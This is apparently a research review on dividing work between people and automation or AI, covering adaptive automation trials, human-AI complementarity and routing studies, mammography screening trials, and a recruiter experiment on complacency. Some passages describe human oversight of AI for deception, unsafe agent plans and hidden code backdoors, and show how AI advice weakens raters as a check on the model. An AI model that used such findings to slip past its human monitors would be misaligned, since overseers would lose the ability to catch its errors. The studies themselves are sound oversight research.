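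Earlier experiments with the index looked more promising, but they used easier comparisons. Freeman and colleagues compared the thermostat arrangement with its reverse, which drives engagement to extremes, so the difference might come from the harm done by the reverse. Prinzel and colleagues found that people tracked about 15% better with the adaptive system than with fully manual control, but those using the adaptive system also had a computer helping them.

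Yoking also has a limitation, because the tracking task kept switching between person and computer for everyone in both of Bailey's experiments. Participants detected 77% to 89% of failures, far above the 33% that volunteers managed in 1993 while tracking by hand throughout. Perhaps frequent switching kept all four groups alert, whatever its timing. The shorter sessions could also explain the difference, as could the recall test, which gave students a reason to look around the screen. A group that always tracked by hand would have helped to separate these explanations.

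### Help for overloaded operators

The vehicle experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues was more favourable to adaptive automation. Sixteen people ran simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets found by a drone, dealt with obstacles in a ground vehicle's path, answered radio calls and watched a map for icons that moved.

Halfway through the mission, software could take over identifying targets. In the static condition it always did, while in the adaptive condition it did so only if the operator had noticed fewer than half of the first four map changes. In the second half, operators noticed 23% of changes without the software, 43% with static help and 58% with adaptive help. They rated their workload at 42.5, 32.5 and 23.8 out of 100 respectively, and answered radio calls faster with adaptive help than with static help.

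This evidence for a performance trigger is weaker than it looks, because almost everyone qualified for the help. Each person did four missions in the adaptive condition, making 64 in all, and the software switched on in 60 of them, including every mission with a heavier load. In those heavier missions, the adaptive and static conditions gave people the same help from the same moment until the end.

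The trigger can't easily explain a gap of 15 percentage points between two nearly identical conditions. The trigger could have mattered only in the four missions where operators went without the software, and losing an aid would not normally improve their scores. The gap may be due to chance or to some difference in how the conditions were run. The experiment is good evidence that taking a task off busy people frees attention for the rest of their work, but weak evidence that it helps to wait until their performance drops. A better test would have included a yoked group and used a threshold that about half of the operators met.

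*AdaptiveCoPilot* had a control condition closer to yoking. Wen and colleagues had eight licensed pilots go through part of a Black Hawk helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality. Sensors shone near-infrared light into the forehead to measure blood oxygen, and software classified the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, overloaded or about right. A language model then chose whether to give the next instruction as text, speech or a translucent hand pointing at the right control. In the control condition, the form of guidance was chosen at random. Pilots also did the checklist with no guidance beyond error alerts.

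Working memory was in the "about right" state most often with adaptive guidance. Attention did not differ between conditions, and perception did best with random guidance. These outcomes come from the same brain classifier that controlled the adaptive guidance, so they partly measure whether the system met its own target. Pilots made about a third fewer checklist errors without guidance than with adaptive guidance, which was no better than random guidance. The abstract reports shorter completion times, but the differences were not significant.

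Wen and colleagues suggest that pilots may have lost focus and grown complacent because the tips told them what to do. If so, an assistant designed to keep workload in the right range caused some of the problem it was meant to prevent. Eight pilots are too few to establish this. The system also changed only the guidance, so the pilot still did every step of the task.

### When the person makes the switch

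In Bailey's second experiment, students who controlled the automation rated their workload at 73.5, compared with 60.5 for their yoked partners, who had identical breaks. The students in control also made 43% more error on the fuel task. They caught slightly more of the gauge failures, but that difference was not significant.

Bailey and colleagues concluded that deciding when to ask for help is an extra task. Most students used the automation only about 7% of the time, or around six key presses in a 15-minute trial. Six presses take little effort, so the students presumably spent most of it tracking their own performance and deciding whether to press.

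Students who switched more often also tracked worse, but poor tracking may have caused the switching, since someone struggling with the joystick has more reason to ask for help.

The only significant difference Bailey and colleagues found between the adaptive and adaptable groups was in workload, which was 20% lower on the adaptive system. This comparison is less reliable than the yoked ones because the groups came from separate experiments, but the two yoked groups gave similar workload ratings, which is some reassurance.

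A recent experiment in a less hectic setting supports the same conclusion. In *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation* (2022), Gloria Calhoun argued for leaving people in charge. *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) responds with a study of 27 people assembling gearboxes with a robot. For six of them, the robot slowed down automatically as their head or hands came near, while eleven could choose among three speeds with buttons and ten worked with a robot at a constant speed.

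People who controlled the robot's speed with buttons felt they had more autonomy than people whose robot ran at a constant speed, but they also found the work more demanding, though they changed the speed only about once on average. People whose robot changed speed automatically reported more "flow", or absorption in the work, than those with the constant-speed robot. They also finished fastest, but the constant-speed robot ran at 65% of its top speed while the others could reach 100%, so the differences in time mostly reflect the speed settings.

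The extra demand shrank with practice. On the first gearbox, the button group rated demands at 3.1 and the constant group at 2.0, but by the fourth the ratings were 1.7 and 1.4. Bailey's students used their system for only about an hour, and some of their extra workload might also have faded over weeks of use. The ratings are rough because the groups were small. A more important limitation is that only the robot's speed changed, so the division of work stayed the same.

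The gearbox study did not examine complacency, but it cites a 2012 paper by Kidwell and colleagues that makes the best case here for adaptable automation. According to that paper, letting people control the switch can reduce complacency and improve monitoring, but it also gives them more work. The extra work might benefit an operator who has too little to do.

In an intermediate arrangement, the system suggests a hand-off and the person accepts or ignores it. Vogl and colleagues tested this with 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. When modelled workload rose above an upper threshold, an on-screen switch turned red to suggest automating a particular task. When workload fell below a lower threshold, a switch turned green to suggest taking a task back. With forced hand-offs, the system made the same kinds of change without the aviator's approval.

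The aviators reported no more workload with suggestions than with forced hand-offs, and if anything their ratings during the task were a little lower. This fits the explanation that Bailey's students found it tiring to monitor themselves, since here the software did the monitoring and the pilot only had to agree. But the experiment had no yoked controls, so the two arrangements may have automated different tasks or automated them for different lengths of time.

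### What switching costs

An operator may not notice when a task switches between person and computer, or may be busy with something else at the time. The Army experiment measured aviators' comprehension by freezing the simulation and asking them questions. They scored about 84% with suggested hand-offs and 64% with forced ones. One question was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which gave an advantage to people who had made those decisions themselves. Still, Bainbridge warned about operators not knowing which tasks the computer has, and asking for their consent seems to reduce that confusion.

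In the same experiment, asking pilots for consent lowered their scores on questions about the current state of the instruments from about 64% to 56%, perhaps because they were busy considering suggestions.

While the computer ran the fuel task, the aviators also spent less of their viewing time on it when hand-offs were suggested (about 13%) than when they were forced (26%). Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. It could equally be complacency, since volunteers in the gauge experiments also looked away from automated tasks. The automation in this study achieved only about 80% of a perfect score, so there were many errors to catch. To tell trust from complacency, the experimenters would have had to measure how many of those errors the aviators caught.

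Designers often try to prevent surprise by showing people what the automation is doing and why. In half the sessions, aviators had an extra panel showing their estimated workload and the two threshold lines that triggered a hand-off. Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased workload and reduced awareness, and they recommend hiding it during demanding flight. Their averages don't fit this conclusion very well, so the case for hiding the panel is unproven. With the panel, aviators scored higher on multitasking efficiency (0.80 compared with 0.63) and on predicting what would happen next (63% compared with 29%), but lower on comprehension. They rated their workload about the same with and without it.

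In Bailey's second experiment, the yoked students could not choose when their joystick stopped or started working, yet they did better on the fuel task than the students who could. Surprise therefore probably does not explain the results. In that setting, having to choose did more harm than being interrupted. The stakes were low, though, and a tracking task is easy to resume because the target is in plain view. Drivers who must take over from a car on a real road have far more to catch up on.

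Any automatic trigger risks switching a task back and forth frequently. If a student tracking by hand becomes highly engaged, the computer takes over, the student relaxes, the index falls, and the computer hands the task straight back. In Bailey's first experiment, the computer kept the tracking task for an average of only ten seconds at a time. If it had the task half of the time, there would be 45 automated spells in a 15-minute trial. Wen and colleagues warn that such frequent changes can undermine people's sense of control, and that unexpected ones can confuse them.

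A designer can reduce the swings by setting separate workload thresholds for handing a task over and handing it back, as the Army system did. While workload stays between the upper and lower thresholds, the system doesn't reassign tasks. The vehicle experiment avoided the problem by allowing only one switch per mission. Both methods make the system steadier but slower to respond.

Forced hand-offs remain necessary when a person can't respond, such as when a pilot has lost consciousness. Vogl and colleagues would reserve them for such emergencies and otherwise ask for consent. But under that policy, a complacent operator who has stopped paying attention may ignore the suggestion to take a task back.

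### What the reviews add

Reviews of this research are weaker evidence than their size suggests. *Adaptive Automation* (Bernabei and Costantino, 2024) examined 181 documents, mostly found through a single database. It reports that people had less workload, fatigue and anxiety with adaptable automation than with adaptive automation, the opposite of what Bailey and colleagues found. But it cites only two experiments for this, and it recorded theories, models and fields of application rather than the size of each effect, so it can't be used to settle a disagreement between small experiments that used different tasks and different switches. It also cites three experiments in which a hybrid, where sometimes the person and sometimes the machine has authority to switch, gave better performance and lower workload than either arrangement alone.

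In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) narrowed 2,555 search results, about half of them duplicates, to 133 articles. Most were literature reviews, design specifications or philosophical papers, and only 13 used a working adaptive system in aviation.

They drew 40 recommendations from these 13 systems and used their own judgement to condense them into ten. One of the 40 is to return manual control to pilots periodically so that they stay engaged, which is close to what Zerilli and colleagues proposed. The 13 systems were too different to compare directly, so the review does not estimate how often pilots should take back control, for how long, or how much complacency this would prevent.

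## Experiments in which people and AI share judgement tasks

In the gauge-monitoring experiments, volunteers missed faults mostly because they were looking elsewhere. In another large group of experiments, people look at every case, and researchers test whether a person and an AI together judge it better than either does alone. They give the same questions to people, to an AI and to some combination of the two, and score all three against known answers. The complementarity gain is the combination's accuracy minus the accuracy of whichever did better alone. This gain has usually been small, and often negative.

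### The record up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they expressed differences in average performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower). So the AI usually helped the person, but an organisation that cared only about the measured result would have done better to use just the person or just the AI, whichever performed better.

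The effect of combining people and AI depended heavily on which was better alone, with a gain of 0.46 when people were better and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI when telling birds apart. They scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI when spotting fake hotel reviews, four points below the AI's own score.

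In more than 95% of the arrangements, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Such a person can do worse than the AI alone only by overruling its right answers more often than its wrong ones. Someone who approved everything without looking would have matched the AI. The losses therefore come from people wrongly overruling the AI rather than from complacency, which supports Zerilli and colleagues' view that people should leave the machine's results alone where the machine is clearly better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that only people who are good at a task know when to trust themselves.

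Only three of the 106 experiments tested the division that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, which gives people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The average gain was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87, so it is unclear whether this division helps or hurts performance.

Tasks in which people create something, such as a text or an image, showed an average gain of 0.19, compared with an average loss of 0.27 for decisions, in which people choose from a list. The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. Explaining the AI's answers to people, or telling them how confident it was, made no significant difference.

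### Routing in three later studies

Three later studies tested routing on work that AI developers need done, such as checking whether a model's statements are true or whether it is deceiving its user. Rishub Jain worked on all three, so they are not fully independent. The first, by Jain and colleagues, covered fact-checking. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) widened the range of questions, and Shi and colleagues moved to tasks closer to AI safety. In the table, the scores for people are based on the most common answer among several raters, which is more accurate than a typical rater's answer.

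| Study | AI | AI alone | People alone | With routing | With perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | A fact-checker built at Google DeepMind | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | Not given |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | About 78% |
| Shi and colleagues | Sonnet | 65.3% | 62.5% | No gain on average | 78.0% |

Routing worked best in fact-checking. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters were right 71.3% of the time. Handing these sentences to the raters therefore produced about 30 more correct judgements, or 1.6% of the whole set. The true gain may be a little lower, because Jain and colleagues chose their confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain.

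Xu and colleagues avoided that problem by setting their thresholds on 40% of the questions and testing on the rest. The questions came from existing collections and ranged from reading comprehension to graduate-level science. Routing produced about four more correct answers out of 952. By the researchers' estimate, a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain could easily be luck.

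GPT-5-mini's uncertainty poorly predicted where people could help. On the 122 test questions where it was least confident, it got 37.7% right, while people working unaided got 28.4% right. Only people had the right answer on about 9% of all questions, and the AI's confidence did not identify these questions. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

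People and AI did about equally well on the tasks that Shi and colleagues chose. On 12.7% of the 3,957 questions only the people were right, and on 15.5% only Sonnet was, so a router that sent each question to the right one could do much better than either alone. The researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure, rescaling and pairing of people with a model. For each combination they counted only the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which overstates how well routing works. Even so, routing scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two alone.

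Shi and colleagues also tried routing questions by subject matter. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people were good at catching social manipulation and everyday fraud, while the AI was better at catching sabotage hidden in routine operations and at questions that link several facts. Shi and colleagues turned observations like these into instructions, in effect a Fitts list for language models, which GPT-5.4-mini used to decide who should answer each question. This routing helped on a set of questions about lying and hurt on a set about culture. On average, it did about a point worse than leaving everything to the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

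Replacing the people with a second AI would be cheaper, but Sonnet and Gemini tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. Perfect routing between the two models would have reached 74.9%, three or four points less than perfect routing between people and one model. The people had knowledge that the second AI lacked, but no router could identify when it would help.

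### Showing people the AI's work

An organisation can let people answer with the AI's help instead of choosing who answers. Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 70. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output on sentences it was unsure about.

On the 280 least certain sentences, unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time. Raters who saw only the AI's search results and the passages it chose as evidence were right 73.3% of the time, and no other kind of help improved accuracy significantly. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the verdict was right, but did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Raters who saw only the evidence did better than unaided raters when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no worse when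 it was wrong.

Another group saw the AI's arguments for both sides. The arguments didn't mislead them, but didn't help them either. This group had at least twice as much text to read as any other, so they may have skipped it.

Showing evidence without a verdict is fairly close to complementary coupling, since the AI searches and the person judges. It differs in that the person can't ignore the AI's work, because the judgement depends on it. If the AI misses an important source, the person may never know.

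Jain and colleagues then collected enough ratings with evidence to take majority votes. Routing the uncertain sentences to these raters raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unaided raters. Some of that two-point gain probably came from practice, because the unaided ratings were from the first round, while people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join the later one. In a final round, routing to practised raters without any help raised accuracy to 90.3%, about half of the improvement.

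By that final round, individual raters working alone judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first, though some of the rise may have come from weaker raters dropping out rather than from learning. The evidence no longer helped them measurably, and the fullest display, with the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. A designer who had tested the evidence display only once, on beginners, would have kept using it after it had stopped helping. The right amount of help depends on how skilled the person has become, which is a reason to vary the division of labour even if keeping people alert is not a concern.

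In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, some raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. These raters were right 61.7% of the time, compared with 62.5% for unaided raters. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Overall accuracy barely changed because a rise of 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right made up for most of this loss.

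The raters were almost as accurate as before but much less useful as a check on the AI, because the correct answers they lost were on questions Sonnet got wrong. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, and the raters were right on only 20.6% of those, so the share of all questions on which only people were right fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%. Even a perfect router could then reach only about 72% accuracy, instead of 78%.

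One task resembled real oversight quite closely, since raters judged whether an AI agent's plan was safe. On detailed plans that were unsafe, unaided raters were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for raters who had Sonnet's suggestions.

Giving people several answers to choose from did not make them choose well. On a lie-detection task, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. The screen didn't show which answer was Sonnet's top one, so the raters weren't deferring to a ranking. Perhaps Sonnet's top answer also looked most plausible to them.

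There is no record that Shi and colleagues assigned raters to groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Sonnet also had no web search when advising people, which probably explains some of a 26-point drop on factual questions. Still, Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with GPT-5-mini. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

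### Splitting a question into parts

Xu and colleagues also tested an approach closer to the one Zerilli and colleagues proposed. GPT-5-mini broke each question into parts, about nine on average, and answered them. It flagged any part it was less than 80% confident in. People then answered the flagged parts, and the model assembled a final answer from all the parts.

This helped on questions that are easy to split into parts. Accuracy rose by 10 points on factual questions that need a web search, by 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, and by 25 on questions about long passages of text. It did not change on the three sets of questions about deception, and it fell by 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures come from only 122 questions across eight collections, an average of about 15 per collection, so any of them could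 be far from the true value.

The 25-point gain is also weak evidence about sharing work, because GPT-5-mini did nearly all the parts in that collection and people received only 0.5%. The 10-point gain on factual questions is better evidence, since people received almost half of the parts there.

The more instructive failure was on deception, where the model had to help decide whether an AI assistant in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. When the conversation was about gardening, the model listed questions about gardening and none about the assistant's behaviour, so nobody considered that behaviour. At the border, by contrast, a designer knows beforehand what each check is for, so an officer assigned to search for drugs will look for them. Deception may also not be visible in any single part of a conversation, just as a smuggler who shows one slightly odd sign at each desk can pass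 every desk.

Shi and colleagues tried to repair this by making the model, Gemini, explain how each part bore on the overall question. But Gemini's confidence in its answers was so high that people had little left to do. On the questions about culture, it filled in 96% of the parts in advance, and in 86.5% of sessions it left no part blank. Raters could edit its answers, so most of them were reviewing completed work. Across all the tasks, people using this method correctly answered 21.8% of the questions that Gemini got wrong, compared with 36.2% for people working unaided.

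When a task is divided by the AI's confidence and the AI is confident about nearly everything, people are left mostly monitoring it. A designer who wants people to do more than monitor has to reserve some of the work for them, however confident the AI is.

### Delegation and advice

In most of these arrangements, people receive advice from the AI, seeing its answer before giving their own. In delegation, one party hands over the whole case without seeing how the other would answer it. Delegation keeps the AI from influencing the person's judgement, but whoever hands over the case has to predict who will do better on it.

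In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) had people and an image classifier called Inception v3 sort photographs of animals and everyday objects into categories. People chose from ten categories. The study compared an arrangement in which the classifier passed images to people with one in which people passed images to the classifier. The main experiments had 902 participants.

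People and AI together did better than the AI alone when the AI delegated, even when the people were not very good at the task. When people delegated, the combination did no better than the AI alone, because people didn't know which images they would get right. They had no particular objection to the AI. The researchers taught some of them a sensible rule, to keep the images they were certain about and delegate the rest. They followed it diligently but improved only slightly.

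An invented example shows how much that knowledge helps. Suppose a person would get 70 of 100 images right and the AI would get 80, with independent errors. If the person knows exactly which 30 they would get wrong and hands those to the AI, it gets 24 of them right, for a total of 94. If the person hands over 30 at random, they get 49 of their remaining 70 right and the AI again gets 24, for a total of 73, which is seven fewer than the AI would get alone.

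This counts against letting people decide case by case what to hand over, at least when the AI is better at the task than they are. But it doesn't show that an AI is always the better delegator. Inception v3's scores evidently helped predict which photographs it would get wrong, whereas GPT-5-mini's were no help in predicting which deceptions it would miss.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied how the same people delegate to AI and take advice from it. Twenty-three experienced quiz players, in nine teams, picked AI teammates from a pool of 16 for a series of matches. On some questions an AI could buzz in and answer by itself, and a wrong answer could cost the team points. A team could mute an AI it distrusted, which stopped the AI from buzzing for the rest of the game. On other questions the team first agreed on its own answer, then saw the answers of two AIs,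 with their confidence and explanations, before giving a final answer.

Muting helped eight of the nine teams, and they gained 79% of the extra points that perfect muting would have brought. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, and 18% came too early, by about ten questions in a game of twenty. A single absurd error could lead a team to mute an AI, as one did immediately after the AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

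With advice, the teams got 81.7% of their final answers right, compared with 42.8% of their own first answers and 59.4% for an AI picked at random. The teams' final score was slightly higher than the share of questions on which at least one player or AI started with the right answer, because teams sometimes worked out an answer that none of them had proposed. Teams gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time.

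Several features of the game may explain why advice worked so much better here than in Shi and colleagues' study. The players were experts and could argue with one another. They committed to an answer before seeing the AIs' answers, and they had two AIs to compare. The question writers also tried to write questions on which people and AI have different strengths. Teams improved with practice as well: when the two AIs disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the end of the tournament.

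Teams that compared answers from two AIs missed the right answer 64.5% of the time when one AI had it and the other agreed with the team's wrong answer. The AIs' stated confidence was almost useless for settling such disagreements.

The game cannot show whether delegation or advice is better, because each was used with a different kind of question. No group saw the AI's answer first, so the benefit of answering first is only a plausible guess. It is consistent with what Jain and colleagues found about evidence without a verdict. Both methods make people form a view before the AI's answer can influence it, and in both studies people lost little or nothing when the AI was wrong.

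### Hours, not months

Raters in the fact-checking study worked for one to three hours at a time, those in Shi and colleagues' study worked for about an hour, and the quiz sessions lasted about two hours. Such sessions can measure over-reliance, a form of automation bias in which people follow the AI when it is wrong, but they are much less suited to measuring complacency. Each question stayed on the screen until the rater answered it, so nobody could stop looking the way the volunteers stopped looking at the gauges.

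Sonnet also made errors often, getting more than a third of the questions wrong. If errors were rare, raters might stop checking after a few weeks. Advised raters avoided 20.6% of Sonnet's errors, but a figure like this could be far too optimistic if raters no longer read every case.

Jain and colleagues came closest to following people over time. Their raters improved with practice, but they kept judging sentences themselves, so the study did not measure what happens to people who leave the judging to an AI for a year.

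### How far the models have moved on

Most of these experiments used AI well behind the best. The quiz agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-5-mini is a small version of GPT-5. Shi and colleagues collected their ratings in July and August 2026, but they looked for tasks that are still difficult for AI. They dropped a test of finding hidden backdoors in code, for instance, because their screening model already scored 95.8%. High scores like this were the most common reason for leaving a task out.

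A medical study from October 2026 suggests how wide the gap between AI and physicians can become. Microsoft compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases. The system started with the patient's first complaint, then chose questions and tests. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very difficult published cases. The physicians, who could consult reference materials, were right in 36.1%. In 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

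Most of that performance comes from the underlying model. MAI-DxO has several AI agents act as a team of consultants, but UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt reached 78.9% on the difficult cases without MAI-DxO. The same article notes that the physicians in the study worked alone, although specialists or medical teams usually handle such cases. The gap between the AI and a good hospital would therefore be smaller.

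These scores allow a rough estimate of what routing could add. MAI-DxO was wrong in 16.8% of the difficult cases. If the physicians' errors were independent of the AI's, physicians would be right in 36.1% of those, or about 6% of all the difficult cases. They would be wrong where the AI was right in about 53%, almost nine times as many. In the emergency cases, the two shares would be about 9% and 43%. The routers that Shi and colleagues tested added nothing on average when these shares were 12.7% and 15.5%. Routing should be harder here, because the cases where only the AI is right far outnumber those where only the physician is right. The share of cases where physicians could correct the AI is probably even lower than estimated, since their errors are likely to overlap with the AI's.

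With a gap like this, a hospital that assigned generalists a share of the difficult diagnoses would mostly be giving them practice and causing extra errors. However, the simulation left out examining and talking to the patient, which is the doctor's part of the job rather than the AI's. The scores don't measure how well doctors do this part or how much the diagnosis depends on it.

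## Field trials in clinics and hiring

The largest field trials of judgement shared between people and AI come from breast screening, where researchers can follow women for years and count the cancers that screening missed. These trials measure how well the whole programme works, but not how closely the radiologists looked at the images. Field studies of recruiters and of doctors who examine the bowel come closer to measuring effort and skill, though they are smaller and easier to dispute.

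### One radiologist or two

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for regular mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

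*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the scans went to a single reader. With two readers for the rest, every 100 women required about 110 readings (90 + 20) instead of 200. This is 45% fewer, close to the 44% reduction the researchers measured.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that 6.4 cancers were found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, which are 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

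Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support, 82 compared with 93. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial does show that screening with AI support was not much worse than screening without it, because even an 18% increase is below the 20% limit the researchers had set beforehand.

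Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, with no increase in false alarms. Calculated from these percentages, the number of cancers caught by screening was about 338 in the AI group and 262 in the other. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers caught, but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones probably would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some may be slow-growing cancers that the next screening round would have caught, and others might never have done harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the cancers it found were harmless.

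Complacency could have affected these results. A radiologist who relied on the software's marks and skimmed the rest of the scan would miss cancers the software had not marked, and some of those would later appear as interval cancers. The interval cancer rate did not rise noticeably, so any complacency did not outweigh the benefits of the software. The trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists stayed alert.

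In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI marks. On cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the marks to 39% with them. The experimenters had deliberately included many AI errors, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic.

Both results can be true. Suppose the software fails to mark 10 of every 100 cancers. If radiologists' detection rate on those ten falls from 71% to 39%, they miss about three more cancers. If the marks also help them find four more of the other 90, the programme still finds more cancers overall, even though its radiologists have become a poor check on the software.

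Other screening programmes have also found more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in a German study of 463,094 women, and from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark, where reading work fell by a third. Neither study was a randomised trial. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, the rate was 5.70 with AI and 5.01 without, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. That review advises against averaging the results of such trials because they were designed to answer different questions.

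### Scans that no radiologist reads

A radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, so the arrangement was supplementary coupling. It also left a lot of dull work, as data from 99,489 women in Norway's screening programme suggest. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, scans that the AI scored from 1 to 7 made up 71% of the total but contained only 21 of the 688 cancers that screening had found. Someone reading only those scans would see one such cancer in about 3,400 scans.

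If nobody read the low-scoring scans, the radiologists' remaining scans would contain about 23 cancers per 1,000 instead of 7. Screening would miss 21 cancers, or about 0.2 per 1,000 women screened. A more cautious rule, leaving only scans scored 1 to 5 unread, would cut reading by 55% and miss 15 cancers. These figures come from a simulation on old scans, and they count only cancers that the radiologists had caught.

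Researchers in Spain have since tried this approach in a prospective study of 31,301 women. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, the AI cleared about two-thirds of the scans as low-risk without a radiologist reading them, and screening found more cancers. This is routing, but it resembles complementary coupling in that nobody redoes the AI's share.

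Radiologists can't become complacent about scans they never see. The larger share of cancers in the remaining scans might also help them stay alert, because careful reading finds a cancer more often. This is an inference from the numbers, and counting cancers doesn't test whether radiologists are more alert.

Nobody catches the AI's errors on the cleared scans either, until a woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. The MASAI researchers needed two years of follow-up to count interval cancers. If a software update made the AI worse, a programme that relied on interval cancers might also take two years to notice. Auditing a random sample would be as laborious as it is for passports, because only about one in 3,400 cleared scans contains a detectable cancer.

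A person who can overrule the AI may also dismiss its correct findings. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in which radiologists acted as second readers after an AI. The radiologists missed 45 cancers, including 13 that the AI had correctly flagged and they dismissed. Neither reader detected the other 32.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, an AI reading alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 93% to 104%). By that measure the AI did about as well as the radiologists, but it was not nearly perfect, because two radiologists also miss cancers.

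Programmes also need enough radiologists for when the AI isn't available. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that, during one study in Aberdeen, a coding error stopped 29% of women's scans from reaching the AI, and the software rejected 10% of those that did. A programme staffed to read only a third of its scans would have struggled.

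### Recruiters with better and worse tools

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people take less care when their AI is better. The idea comes from a model of rational neglect. The model assumes that checking always gives the right answer, but that people check only when the AI errs often enough to make the effort worthwhile. In this model, results can therefore get worse as the AI improves, until it is nearly perfect.

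For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each to judge 44 job applications and pick out candidates with enough mathematical ability for a software job. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each had a known right answer. Recruiters earned their usual rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

Recruiters worked either without AI or with one of three tools, which were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Those with a tool knew roughly how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged 32 without feedback. The table combines the average for the group without AI with the estimated effect of each tool. It excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

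| | No AI | 75% tool | 85% tool | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Recommendations followed | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the weaker tool made one more correct decision per 100 than those with the better one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua's main result comes from a ten-point score that also counts how confident recruiters were. Recruiters with the weaker tool scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

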